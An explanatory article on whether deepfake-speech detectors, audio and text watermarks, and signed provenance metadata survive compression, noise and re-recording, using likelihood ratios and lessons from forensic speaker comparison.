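# Whether provenance checks on AI output survive compression, noise and re-recording, and what forensic speaker comparison teaches

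## What provenance checks look for and how their errors are counted

A provenance check is any test of whether a recording, image or text came from an AI system, or from a specific AI system. Content has usually changed by the time someone checks it. Apps compress it, users crop or forward it, and some users play it aloud and record it again. The channel is everything that happens to content between its creation and the check, and it can weaken or erase the signals the check depends on.

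Suppose someone clones a politician's voice with speech synthesis and sends the result as a voice message. The messaging app compresses the audio with a codec, which shrinks a signal and later reconstructs an approximation of it. Recipients forward the message, and one of them plays it aloud in a kitchen while a friend records it on a second phone. The friend's file goes to an analyst, who must say whether the voice is synthetic. The file is genuine in the sense that a microphone captured real sound, but the synthetic speech in it has been altered by the codec, the loudspeaker, the room's echo and any compression the second phone applied.

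WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a network of experts who examine suspicious clips. Four of the six high-impact cases they investigated in depth in 2023 were audio fakes, according to *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The project's manager thought audio fakes were both the easiest to make and the hardest to detect.

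### Three kinds of check

In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the United States and the European Union. Some used "watermarking" only for hidden signals, some included metadata tags, and some used it for any way of tracing where content came from. An analyst has to distinguish between passive detectors, watermarks and signed metadata, because they keep their evidence in different places and need different preparation.

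A passive detector is a classifier, now usually a neural network, that learns from genuine and synthetic examples to recognize traces left by generation. Nobody has to mark the content beforehand, but the developer needs suitable training examples, and an unknown generator may leave traces that those examples don't contain. For speech, *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five well-understood traces: inconsistencies in the pitch contour, spectra that are too smooth, damaged phase (the timing relations among a sound's frequency components), uneven energy, and faint tones added by neural waveform generators.

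Detectors that learn from examples may rely on traces other than those an engineer would name. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) computed which moments in 100 recordings most affected the scores of three detectors with similar error rates. Three researchers then listened to those moments and labelled them. AASIST depended heavily on non-speech, including unusually clean silences. CA-MHFA reacted to short stretches inside words, such as an "s" that sounded wrong. SLS reacted to word boundaries and missing frequency bands. All three treated a natural breath as a sign of genuine speech.

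To check these labels, Staněk and colleagues replaced most of each detector's internal representation of silence with an average taken from genuine recordings, leaving the decision threshold unchanged. The share of fakes that passed as genuine rose from about 4% to 99.99% for AASIST, but only from 5.3% to 5.5% for CA-MHFA. A large part of a passive detector's evidence can therefore come from pauses, which the kitchen hum also fills in the re-recorded voice message.

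A watermark is a signal hidden in content during or after generation for a matching detector to read. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermark designed for speech, which uses two networks trained together. The first takes a waveform *s* and outputs a second waveform *δ* of the same length, and the watermarked audio is *s* + *δ*. Training pushes *δ* to be inaudible, partly by placing it beneath louder sounds in the same frequency range, where people fail to hear it. The second network, the detector, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every sample, 16,000 per second, and by default a recording counts as watermarked if the average exceeds 0.5. The watermark can also carry a short message to identify the version of the model that produced the speech.

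For audio, the evidence is in the sound itself, and for images it is in the pixels. Text has no continuous signal to alter, so SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, biases the choice of words. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) compete in rounds scored by pseudorandom functions, and the detector later looks for the statistical pattern those rounds leave in the text.

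Watermarking requires more preparation than passive detection. The maker must add the mark before releasing the content, and the analyst needs the right detector and, for some schemes, a secret key. Coverage has widened, and in May 2026 Google named OpenAI and the voice-synthesis company ElevenLabs among the adopters of its SynthID watermark. But Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that malicious content from open-source models will not carry the mark. When a mark is present, it identifies the source, whereas a classifier that only detects synthetic voices does not indicate which system made them.

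Signed metadata is stored in a record of origin that accompanies the file, not in the sound itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for such records, called Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes a set of statements about the content, such as "created" or "edited", together with a digital signature and a cryptographic link to the exact file, so that any change to the file invalidates the record. The maker must have opted in, and the analyst needs the file with its record still attached. A valid record shows who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but the signed statements may still be false. In the kitchen case, the second phone created a new file without any record the original audio may have had.

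### Thresholds and error rates

Checking a signature gives a definite result, but passive detectors and watermark detectors output a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. That choice affects two rates. The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated or watermarked items that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human or unmarked items that it flags. The counts below are a made-up example for a detector that has scored 200 synthetic and 1,000 genuine recordings between 0 and 1.

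| Threshold | Synthetic flagged (of 200) | Genuine flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 196 | 150 | 98% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 160 | 5 | 80% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 5% of the synthetic recordings and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. Because the two error rates are equal at this threshold, the detector's equal error rate (EER) is 5%. At a threshold of 0.8, it wrongly flags 45 fewer genuine recordings but misses 30 more synthetic ones. Which threshold is better depends on how the detector is used.

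Speech researchers often label these errors the opposite way, which makes their papers easy to misread. In *ASVspoof 5* (2024), part of a long-running series of detection challenges, a "miss" is a genuine recording that the system rejects, and a "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts.

The EER is useful for ranking detectors and therefore dominates the literature, but it is a poor guide to what will happen in a case. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out that the threshold behind the EER comes from a test set whose labels the researchers already know, whereas an analyst with an unlabelled file has to fix a threshold in advance. They also prove that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can change the EER, because if the threshold is rescaled in the same way, every recording stays on the same side of it. The EER therefore measures how well a detector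 ranks recordings but not what any particular score means, and a detector whose scores all lie between 0.01 and 0.02 can have the same EER as one whose scores spread from 0 to 1.

When Staněk and colleagues altered the silences in recordings, AASIST's EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. The scores of fake and genuine recordings had moved together, so their ranking was preserved, but the old threshold had become useless.

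A small false positive rate can also be misleading when genuine content vastly outnumbers synthetic content. San Roman and colleagues imagine a platform that processes a billion audio samples a day, using a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 50%. Staff would have about a million false alarms to review every day, and the detector would miss half of the watermarked samples. That volume is realistic, since WhatsApp reported in 2022 that its users sent an average of seven billion voice notes a day.

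### From a flag to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the invented detector, with its threshold at 0.5, flags the kitchen recording. How far this should shift anyone's opinion depends on the probability of a flag under each of two competing statements, or propositions: 95% if the voice is synthetic and 5% if it is human. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the evidence under the first proposition divided by its probability under the second, here 95/5 = 19. An LR of 1 favours neither proposition, and an LR below 1 favours the second.

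What someone should then believe depends also on what they believed beforehand. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

The prior odds are the odds that the voice is synthetic in light of everything except this test, and the posterior odds take the test into account. With the same flag and two different starting points:

- 1/100 × 19 = 19/100, a probability of about 16% that the voice is synthetic
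- 1/1 × 19 = 19/1, a probability of 95%

The first line might suit a platform where one voice message in a hundred or so is fake, and the second a dispute in which the other evidence is evenly balanced. The detector's contribution is identical in both. (The figure of 19 also presupposes that the error rates come from recordings like the one in hand. Rates measured on clean studio speech would not do for the kitchen.)

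A flag alone discards information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same flag. An analyst can instead use the score itself, comparing how probable a score near that value is among synthetic recordings and among genuine ones.

Commercial tools tend to report something other than a likelihood ratio. *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026), an article for lawyers, gives the example of a tool that reports an "86% likelihood that this video is a deepfake". This number may be a raw score that happens to lie between 0 and 1, in which case the percent sign is unjustified. Or it may be an attempt at a posterior probability, which depends on somebody's prior odds.

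The second possibility can change which way the evidence points. A probability of 86% corresponds to odds of about 6.1 to 1. If the tool's prior odds were even, the LR was 6.1. If its developers trained it on nine fakes for every genuine item and its prior odds matched those proportions, the LR was 6.1/9, or about 0.7, and the evidence pointed weakly towards the video being *genuine*. Lopsided collections are fairly common. The portion of the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark that Zhou and Wang used held 28,362 synthetic recordings and 3,300 genuine ones. A judge who hears only "86%" cannot tell which prior odds are built into it.

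Zotovic and colleagues also object that these percentages come without alternative explanations, such as compression artefacts. A likelihood ratio makes such explanations harder to omit, because its denominator is the probability of the same evidence if the recording is genuine. To estimate that probability properly, an analyst has to ask how often human speech would score 0.86 after passing through a messaging app, a loudspeaker and a second phone.

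Following forensic practice, Negroni and colleagues make the examiner responsible for the LR and leave the court to decide the prior odds and how serious each type of error is. A court that started from even odds, and thought it ten times worse to reject a genuine recording than to accept a fake, would need an LR above 10 before treating the recording as synthetic. Negroni and colleagues also warn that rescaling a 0-to-1 score to an unlimited range does not turn it into a log-likelihood ratio. That requires a separate calibration step, using data representative of the target conditions.

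### Forensic speaker comparison

Forensic speaker comparison (also called forensic voice comparison) assesses, for use in court, whether two recordings are of the same person. Usually one recording is of a known person, such as a defendant, and the other is of a disputed speaker. Practitioners listen, measure acoustic properties such as pitch and resonances, or run automatic systems under human supervision. Similarity between the voices is not enough with any of these techniques, as Morrison and Enzinger (2019) show with simulated data in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*. In their example, the disputed voice has an average pitch of 99 Hz, which fits the defendant well, but many other men have voices near that pitch. The likelihood of that pitch if the defendant was speaking, divided by its likelihood if another man was, gives a likelihood ratio (LR) of only about 3.1. The LR would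 have been higher if the pitch had fit the defendant equally well but been rarer among other men.

Forensic speaker comparison deals with recordings much like the kitchen recording. Morrison and Enzinger describe recordings a few seconds long, with traffic or ventilation noise, made with distant or hidden microphones, sent over telephone networks and saved as MP3s. Differences in recording conditions can make one speaker sound like two or hide a real difference between speakers. A traditional telephone line passes only about 300 Hz to 3.4 kHz, which often removes the high-frequency part of an "s". This loss affects both phoneticians, who use the sound to help tell speakers apart, and detectors like CA-MHFA, which find traces of synthesis in it.

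Practitioners of speaker comparison began calibrating scores into likelihood ratios around 2007. In fake audio detection, calibration has received "limited attention", according to *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for detecting fake audio. The parallel is imperfect because an analyst comparing speakers has a reference recording of a known person, while an analyst of a suspected fake often has no sample from the generator that might have made it. Generators also change from one release to the next, so a collection of synthetic speech goes out of date much sooner than a collection of human voices.

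## Deciding which question the check must answer

A lawyer who brings in the kitchen recording will probably ask whether it is real. The analyst has to turn that question into a pair of propositions that a tool can compare, and at least four pairs are possible.

| Propositions | Usual check | What a clear result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The politician spoke, or another person did | Speaker comparison with a reference recording | Whether any person spoke the words |
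| The speech is synthetic, or it is human | Passive detector | Whose voice it resembles and who made it |
| Provider X marked the content, or did not | X's own watermark or metadata reader | Whether another company's tool made it |
| Someone altered the file after signing, or nobody did | Signature validation | Whether the speech was synthetic to begin with |

Suppose someone made a good clone with ElevenLabs, and the second phone signs every file it records. A speaker comparison would favour the politician as the speaker. A passive detector that coped with the kitchen noise would favour synthetic speech, and a watermark reader might find a SynthID mark. The signature would be valid, because nobody changed the file after the second phone created it. These results are compatible, but an analyst who offered any one of them as the answer to the lawyer's question would mislead the court.

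### What a mark or a signature settles

A provider's own checking tool tests only whether that provider's tools processed the content. OpenAI runs a public page for checking images, audio and PDFs, and explains a positive result as evidence that one of its tools probably processed the content. The mark does not show how much the tool contributed or whether it was editing something the user had uploaded, so a positive result does not establish that the content is synthetic.

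A negative result is even weaker evidence. Compression may have degraded the watermark, the clip may be too short, or it may come from a product that OpenAI does not mark. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company extended SynthID to audio in July 2026, so even a perfect copy of a clip from that spring would have no SynthID mark. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that the OpenAI and Google checkers each work only on their own company's content, while Meta uses a separate watermark called Content Seal. The proposition therefore has to name the provider, because a clip without one company's mark may have come from another company's product.

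Checking signed metadata can produce two results that are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers who automate these checks, lists one field for the state of an image's signed record (trusted, valid, invalid or not present) and another for whether OpenAI issued a record of AI generation. A news photograph with intact credentials from a camera maker could have a trusted record and an OpenAI result of "not detected". Someone who saw only "not detected" might wrongly conclude that the photograph had no credentials. For audio, the service returns only a watermark result, so an analyst cannot use it to tell whether a voice message has changed since it was signed.

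### Why a good clone passes a speaker comparison

The likelihood ratio (LR) in a speaker comparison measures how much more probable the recording's features are if the known speaker is talking than if some other person is. Neither hypothesis covers a voice clone. Cloning software copies the features that the comparison measures, so a good clone may produce a high LR about as often as the real speaker does.

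In a made-up case, the comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 30 for the politician against another person, and the clone produces the same evidence as often as the politician does.

| Explanation | Probability before | Relative likelihood of the evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The politician spoke | 50% | 30 | 88.5% |
| Another person spoke | 45% | 1 | 2.7% |
| A clone of the politician | 5% | 30 | 8.8% |

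The comparison has almost ruled out the other person, which makes the clone more probable than it was before the test. The odds of politician against clone are still 10 to 1, and a higher LR would not change them.

Ordinary listeners also respond very differently to the two questions. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with ElevenLabs. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, though they rarely made that mistake with two similar-sounding real people. Another group heard single clips and had to say which were AI-generated. They identified only about 60% of the clones.

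A measurement that helps tell speakers apart may not help expose a clone. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built separate statistical models of real and cloned speech and compared how well various features separated them. For one speaker, the resonances of the vowel in "book" gave an EER of 5.8%, while long-term pitch gave 38.1%, not far from guessing. However, the same vowel also separated two sets of the speaker's genuine recordings, made in different sessions, with an EER of 16.8%, so part of the apparent difference between real and cloned speech may come from ordinary changes in the voice or microphone.

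### Two forensic examiners and a modern clone

Trained examiners might still notice that something is wrong. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases.

Each test recording contained four sentences, which were all genuine, all synthetic, or all genuine except one. The researchers made the fakes with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and version 1 of ElevenLabs from 2024, using about three minutes of each target's speech. There were 45 English recordings of nine public figures and 20 Czech recordings of four others.

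Both examiners first labelled every sentence as genuine or synthetic by ear, without forensic tools or reference recordings. In the fully synthetic recordings, they correctly labelled 94% of the YourTTS sentences in English and 84% in Czech, but only 65% of the ElevenLabs sentences in English and 63% in Czech. Their casework is in Czech, so difficulty with English cannot fully explain the sentences they missed.

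The 63% is an average of two people who erred in opposite directions.

| Czech sentences labelled correctly | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Examiner B's perfect score on the clones means little, because B said "synthetic" for all of the ElevenLabs sentences but also for 11 of the 16 genuine ones. That verdict therefore has an LR of only about 1.5. Examiner A's verdict of "genuine" is no stronger, with an LR of about 1.3 in favour of human speech. Sixteen sentences from four speakers are far too few to estimate either ratio properly. Both examiners seem to have known they were close to guessing. They made 44 of their 46 errors on the Czech set with low certainty and none with high certainty.

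Examiner A then analysed the 20 Czech recordings as if for a case, using the usual software and measurements and a separate genuine recording of each speaker. A knew that some of the recordings were wholly or partly synthetic, and was told to consider this in the conclusion.

| Czech recordings, four of each kind | Same-speaker LR | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
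| YourTTS, all sentences | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, all sentences | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| YourTTS, one sentence | 215 in one case | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, one sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

YourTTS, the older system, imitated the speakers so badly that every full clone got a likelihood ratio (LR) below 1. Strictly, an LR below 1 supports a different speaker, and a human impersonator could have produced that result too. Three of the four full ElevenLabs clones fell within the range of the genuine recordings, and Examiner A did not flag the two with LRs of 32.7 and 14.9. The clone with an LR of 32.7 had an average pitch of about 114 Hz, compared with 88 Hz in the reference recording.

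Malinka and colleagues generously counted even a conclusion such as "synthesis or channel effect" as a flag. Such a conclusion would hardly help with the kitchen recording, where a channel effect is certain.

The study used two examiners, a single workup and samples from 2024, so it can show that this failure happens but not how often. The conditions were also easier than in most casework, because the examiners received 44.1 kHz files with the background noise reduced, and Examiner A was looking for synthesis, which the examiner's routine procedure does not test for separately.

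### One synthetic sentence among genuine ones

The speaker-comparison software in the Czech study summarizes a whole recording as one set of numbers before comparing it with the reference. When one sentence in four is synthetic, those numbers mostly reflect the three genuine ones. This probably explains why all four ElevenLabs recordings of this kind got LRs well above 1. The YourTTS recording with an LR of 215 would have looked like strong evidence for the speaker if Examiner A had not heard something odd between the 13th and 17th seconds and given that more weight than the LR. That LR was reasonable for the recording as a whole, since most of it was the target's own speech, but it was no use for a dispute about one sentence.

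Passive detectors that give one verdict per file have the same dilution problem. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's detector on recordings in which a cloned voice spoke some or all of the words.

| Synthetic share of the recording | Share of fakes detected |
|---|---|
| All | 99.97% |
| 50% or more | 95.08% |
| 25–50% | 65.17% |
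| 10–25% | 26.73% |
| Under 10% | 4.00% |

Lowering the threshold would not catch many of the missed fakes, because half of them scored 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

In another test, each recording had a single altered word, and the detector caught between 31% and 37% of the fakes. It caught all of them when the entire file had also passed through the editing program's neural codec, which uses a trained network to compress audio and rebuild the waveform. Selvarajan and colleagues infer that the detector was reacting to traces of the codec across the file rather than to the altered word. The test set contained no genuine recordings, so the results don't establish whether one would set off the detector after passing through the same codec.

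Testing a file in short segments reduces dilution, but it may also flag harmless edits. For example, a producer who trims a pause from an interview leaves a join between two pieces of genuine speech. *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these joins with joins between genuine and synthetic speech. A change in training reduced false alarms on the harmless joins. However, with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the detector also missed more synthetic speech. At 1%, the researchers could not demonstrate an increase. When a recording may have innocent cuts, the question of whether it was edited therefore needs its own pair of propositions.

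### The York and Metropolitan Police project

The University of York and London's Metropolitan Police are developing a method for deepfake voice cases. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes ask whether a known speaker produced a recording or it is a synthetic deepfake. They call this a "different but related question" to speaker comparison. These are the two explanations that stayed at 10 to 1 in the made-up case. Neither explanation covers a human impersonator, so a laboratory would still need to do an ordinary speaker comparison as well.

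Wormald and colleagues recorded 16 speakers, four each of southern standard British, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong English. They are using ElevenLabs to generate speech from text in the speakers' cloned voices and to convert one speaker's voice into another's. The range of accents matters because a cloning system may copy a voice's general quality but get a regional vowel wrong.

In *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*, Bartle, Boyle and colleagues describe two strands of work on a larger police collection of genuine and fake recordings. In one, analysts compare the vowels, consonants, pitch, hesitations and breathing of a questioned voice with those in a reference recording. In the other, they look for signal properties that a listener might miss, such as unusual smoothness or too little variation over time. The team plans to test whatever proves useful on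 recordings it has not used before, and to combine the results with automatic detectors that the police are testing in-house.

Bartle and colleagues write that there is currently "no established and validated framework" for experts who face questions about deepfakes. They have not yet published error rates for their chosen features. The gap also affects genuine recordings, because a defendant can increasingly claim with some plausibility that a real recording is fake, as University of York's *Deepfakes as forensic evidence* notes. Police forces have been slow to prepare for either situation. FSS@York (2026), the university's forensic speech science group, cites a newspaper report from August 2025 that only two British forces had structures in place for AI-generated material.

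### What to write down before running a tool

An analyst can fix the question without waiting for a finished method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, recommend that reports on voice evidence state the competing propositions, the relevant population, the methods and the conditions under which someone validated them. It is safest to write these down before seeing any score, when there is no temptation to choose the proposition that suits the result. For the kitchen recording, the note might contain the following:

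- The main propositions are that the politician spoke the disputed words, or that software generated them in an imitation of the politician's voice.
- The dispute concerns one sentence, from 0:12 to 0:19. The analyst will test that sentence separately as well as the whole recording.
- A human impersonator and a rearrangement of genuine phrases are also possible. They need a speaker comparison and an examination for edits, each with its own conclusion.
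- The file is a second phone's recording of a forwarded voice message. The analyst has asked for the original message and for undisputed recordings of the politician.
- If a provider's reader finds no watermark, the report will name the provider and say that its reader found no mark. It will not treat this as evidence of human speech.
- If the analyst cannot obtain test recordings that resemble this one, the report will give the origin of the speech as inconclusive, whatever score the detector returns.

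## Describing what the channel has removed

To judge what a detector could still find in the kitchen recording, the analyst has to work out how each step changed the sound, from the messaging app's codec to the second phone's compression.

### Sampling limits and perceptual codecs

Digital audio can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Resampling from 48 kHz to 16 kHz therefore removes everything above 8 kHz, including any generation trace or part of a watermark in that range. Converting the file back to 48 kHz leaves the band above 8 kHz empty.

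Codecs often narrow the frequency range as well. Mozilla's *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* lists five bandwidth settings for Opus, a common codec for internet calls and voice messages, with upper limits of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 kHz. Opus can switch between them mid-stream, so different parts of one recording may have lost different frequencies.

Within the band that remains, MP3 and similar codecs save space by dropping what listeners won't miss. Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues, in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*, describe the process:

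1. A filterbank splits each short stretch of sound into many narrow frequency bands.
2. A model of hearing estimates how strong an error in each band could be before a listener noticed it. Loud sounds hide, or mask, weaker ones nearby in frequency and time.
3. The codec rounds the values in each band, using steps just fine enough to keep the rounding error below that threshold.

A noise-like sound can hide errors that are about 6 dB weaker than itself, whereas a pure tone can hide them only if they are about 30 dB weaker. A codec can therefore encode the hiss of an "s" much less accurately than a steady tone.

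The rounding also spreads errors in time. In AAC, a successor to MP3, an error can spread over a whole analysis window of 2,048 samples, or about 43 milliseconds at 48 kHz. If a window contains silence followed by a sudden sound, some of the error falls in the silence. This matters for a detector like AASIST, which relies heavily on unusually clean silences.

### Why inaudible signals are at risk

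AudioSeal relies on auditory masking to hide its watermark. A perceptual codec relies on the same effect to keep its rounding errors inaudible, so it rounds most coarsely where a watermark is easiest to hide.

In this made-up example, the codec rounds to multiples of 4 and the watermark adds 0.5 to each value.

| Original value | With watermark | Original after rounding | Watermarked after rounding |
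|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 10.8 | 12 | 12 |
| 9.8 | 10.3 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If a watermark adds 0.5 to each value and compression then rounds to the nearest multiple of 4, the watermark disappears from the value 10.3, because 10.3 and 10.8 both round to 12. But it changes the result for 9.8 by 4, because 9.8 rounds to 8 and 10.3 rounds to 12. Across thousands of values spread evenly between the rounding points, the average difference stays at 0.5, so a detector that pools many values may still find the watermark beneath the extra noise. In a band so quiet that every value rounds to zero, pooling can't recover the watermark.

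A watermark's designer can respond by making the signal stronger, at the risk that people hear it. Nobody strengthens generation traces, and developers of speech generators work to remove the defects that listeners notice, so the traces that remain tend to be faint and easy for a codec to discard.

### Telephone codecs and lost packets

Phone calls need short delays, so mobile codecs generally predict each moment of speech from what came just before and send corrections. The Adaptive Multi-Rate (AMR) codec switches among eight versions as the connection changes. Kinoshita and Osanai (2022) point out in *Effects of mobile phone transmission on formant measurements* that the analyst usually doesn't know which version was active at any given moment.

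Networks also lose packets. There is no time to resend them during a live call, so the receiving device leaves a gap or fills it with a guess based on the surrounding sound. *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined six speech codecs with packet losses of 0% to 20% to imitate conditions from good to very bad. A voice message normally travels as a file, and the app can request missing packets again. The analyst should therefore expect packet loss in a recorded call but not in the kitchen recording.

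### Loudspeaker, room and microphone

Playing the message aloud adds echoes and noise. If *x* is the sound from the loudspeaker, *h* the room's impulse response, *n* the background noise and *y* the sound that reaches the second phone, then

*y*(*t*) = (*x* \* *h*)(*t*) + *n*(*t*).

The impulse response *h* is what a microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker emitted a single sharp click: the click, a few distinct reflections and a fading tail. The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces every sample of *x* with a scaled copy of *h* and adds up the overlapping copies. If the room returns one echo, half as strong and one step later, then *h* = (1, 0.5), and the sound (2, 0, 4) becomes (2, 1, 4, 2). The pause in the middle of the original sound, the 0, now contains an echo, the 1.

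The loudspeaker and microphone have their own frequency responses. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (Neri and Virtanen, 2025) models the whole chain frequency by frequency. It multiplies the responses of the devices and rooms along each path the sound takes and adds noise at each recording. A small phone loudspeaker that emits almost nothing at 100 Hz multiplies that part of the voice by nearly zero.

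A genuine voice message replayed in a kitchen carries the echoes of two rooms, the one where the person spoke and the kitchen, while speech straight from a generator carries only the kitchen's. This difference is weak evidence because a person speaking close to a phone records little echo, and anyone can add artificial echo to a cloned voice.

Background noise masks faint traces and fills pauses. It also changes how people speak if they can hear it, as Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2020) note in *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison*. Mixing noise into quiet recordings is therefore a poor imitation of someone talking in traffic, but a better one of a recording played in a noisy kitchen, because the noise there can't change how the speaker talked.

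Even a detailed simulation can miss something important. Neri and Virtanen trained detectors of replayed speech entirely on simulated rooms. The detectors' average equal error rates (guessing would give 50%) were between 8.3% and 14.4% on other simulated recordings, but between 19.2% and 61.8% on real recordings made outdoors, in two rooms and in a vehicle.

### Codecs that rebuild the waveform

A neural codec stores a series of choices from learned tables instead of a rounded version of the spectrum. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. An encoder network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed table learned in training. It then looks in another codebook for the entry closest to what the first one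 missed, and so on. A decoder network generates a new waveform from the chosen entries.

An MP3 decoder rebuilds the spectrum from rounded measurements of the original recording. A neural decoder receives only codebook entries and fills in much of the fine detail from what it learned in training. Its output can sound like the same person saying the same words even though the waveform is different throughout.

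If a codec maps a watermarked recording and its unmarked original to the same codebook entries, the decoder produces identical audio from both, and no detector can tell them apart. If the watermark changes a few entries, the decoder may turn the change into something the watermark's detector doesn't recognize. In an early design, Hu and colleagues forced watermarked speech through the codebook step, and the detector recovered less than about 70% of the message bits, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better when they avoided this step while adding the mark and trained the detector on the codec in question.

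Neural codecs can also make human speech look synthetic. Many speech generators use the same kind of decoder, so a codec may leave similar traces in a genuine voice. This fits the earlier test in which a company's detector caught every one-word edit once the whole file had passed through a neural codec. An analyst who suspects that a neural codec was used should make the propositions more specific, because "synthetic" could describe either the voice or only the waveform.

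### The limit on what remains

No channel can make synthetic and human speech easier to distinguish for an analyst who was already using all the evidence. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove in *Fano's inequality for random variables* for a broad family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions.

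Let *P*<sub>S</sub> be the distribution of original recordings if the speech is synthetic and *P*<sub>H</sub> the distribution if it is human. The channel turns an original *x* into a degraded recording *y* with probability *Q*(*y*|*x*). The degraded recordings then have the distributions

*M*<sub>S</sub>(*y*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *Q*(*y*|*x*) *P*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) and *M*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *Q*(*y*|*x*) *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*),

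and the inequality is

*D*(*M*<sub>S</sub> ‖ *M*<sub>H</sub>) ≤ *D*(*P*<sub>S</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>H</sub>).

*D* can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of the LR over synthetic recordings. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, because every LR is then 1.

Suppose a trace appears in 90% of synthetic recordings and 10% of human ones. The channel erases the trace from half the recordings that have it and adds an indistinguishable one to 10% of those that don't. After one pass, the trace appears in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46% of synthetic recordings and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14% of human ones.

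| | Synthetic with trace | Human with trace | LR if found | LR if not found | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| After one pass | 46% | 14% | 3.3 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| After two passes | 28.4% | 15.6% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Each pass multiplies the gap between the two percentages by 0.4, so it falls from 80 points to 32 and then to 12.8. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) defines the general form of this factor, the contraction coefficient, as the largest share of a divergence that a channel can preserve.

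The best attainable evidence moves towards an LR of 1 on average, but single recordings can move the other way. A human recording without the trace had an LR of 0.11, and if the channel happens to create the trace, the LR rises to 3.3. It can't exceed 9, because the LR of a degraded recording is a weighted average of the LRs of the originals that could have produced it.

The inequality also holds only if the channel is the same under both propositions. If the synthetic examples in a test have all been through a messaging app and the human examples have not, a detector can separate them by the app's codec. The test would then appear to show that compression helps detection.

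A particular detector may fall far short of the limit, or produce scores that support the wrong conclusion. Suppose a neural codec preserves every existing trace and creates a similar one in 80% of the recordings that had none. The trace now appears in 98% of synthetic recordings and 82% of human ones, so finding it has an LR of only 1.2. An analyst who relied on the figures for clean recordings would still report an LR of 9 whenever the trace was found, including in those 82% of human recordings. A well-calibrated system gives LRs closer to 1 as conditions get harder, according to *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021). A system calibrated on clean speech may keep giving equally strong LRs even when they are wrong.

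### What telephones do to speaker comparison

Forensic phoneticians have measured this kind of damage for decades, particularly in formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that give vowels their quality. A telephone line weakens frequencies below about 300 Hz, which can reduce the lower side of the first formant and shift its measured peak to a higher frequency. Byrne and Foulkes (2004), in *The 'Mobile Phone Effect' on vowel formants*, compared mobile phone and direct recordings of 12 speakers and found first-formant values 29% higher in the phone recordings.

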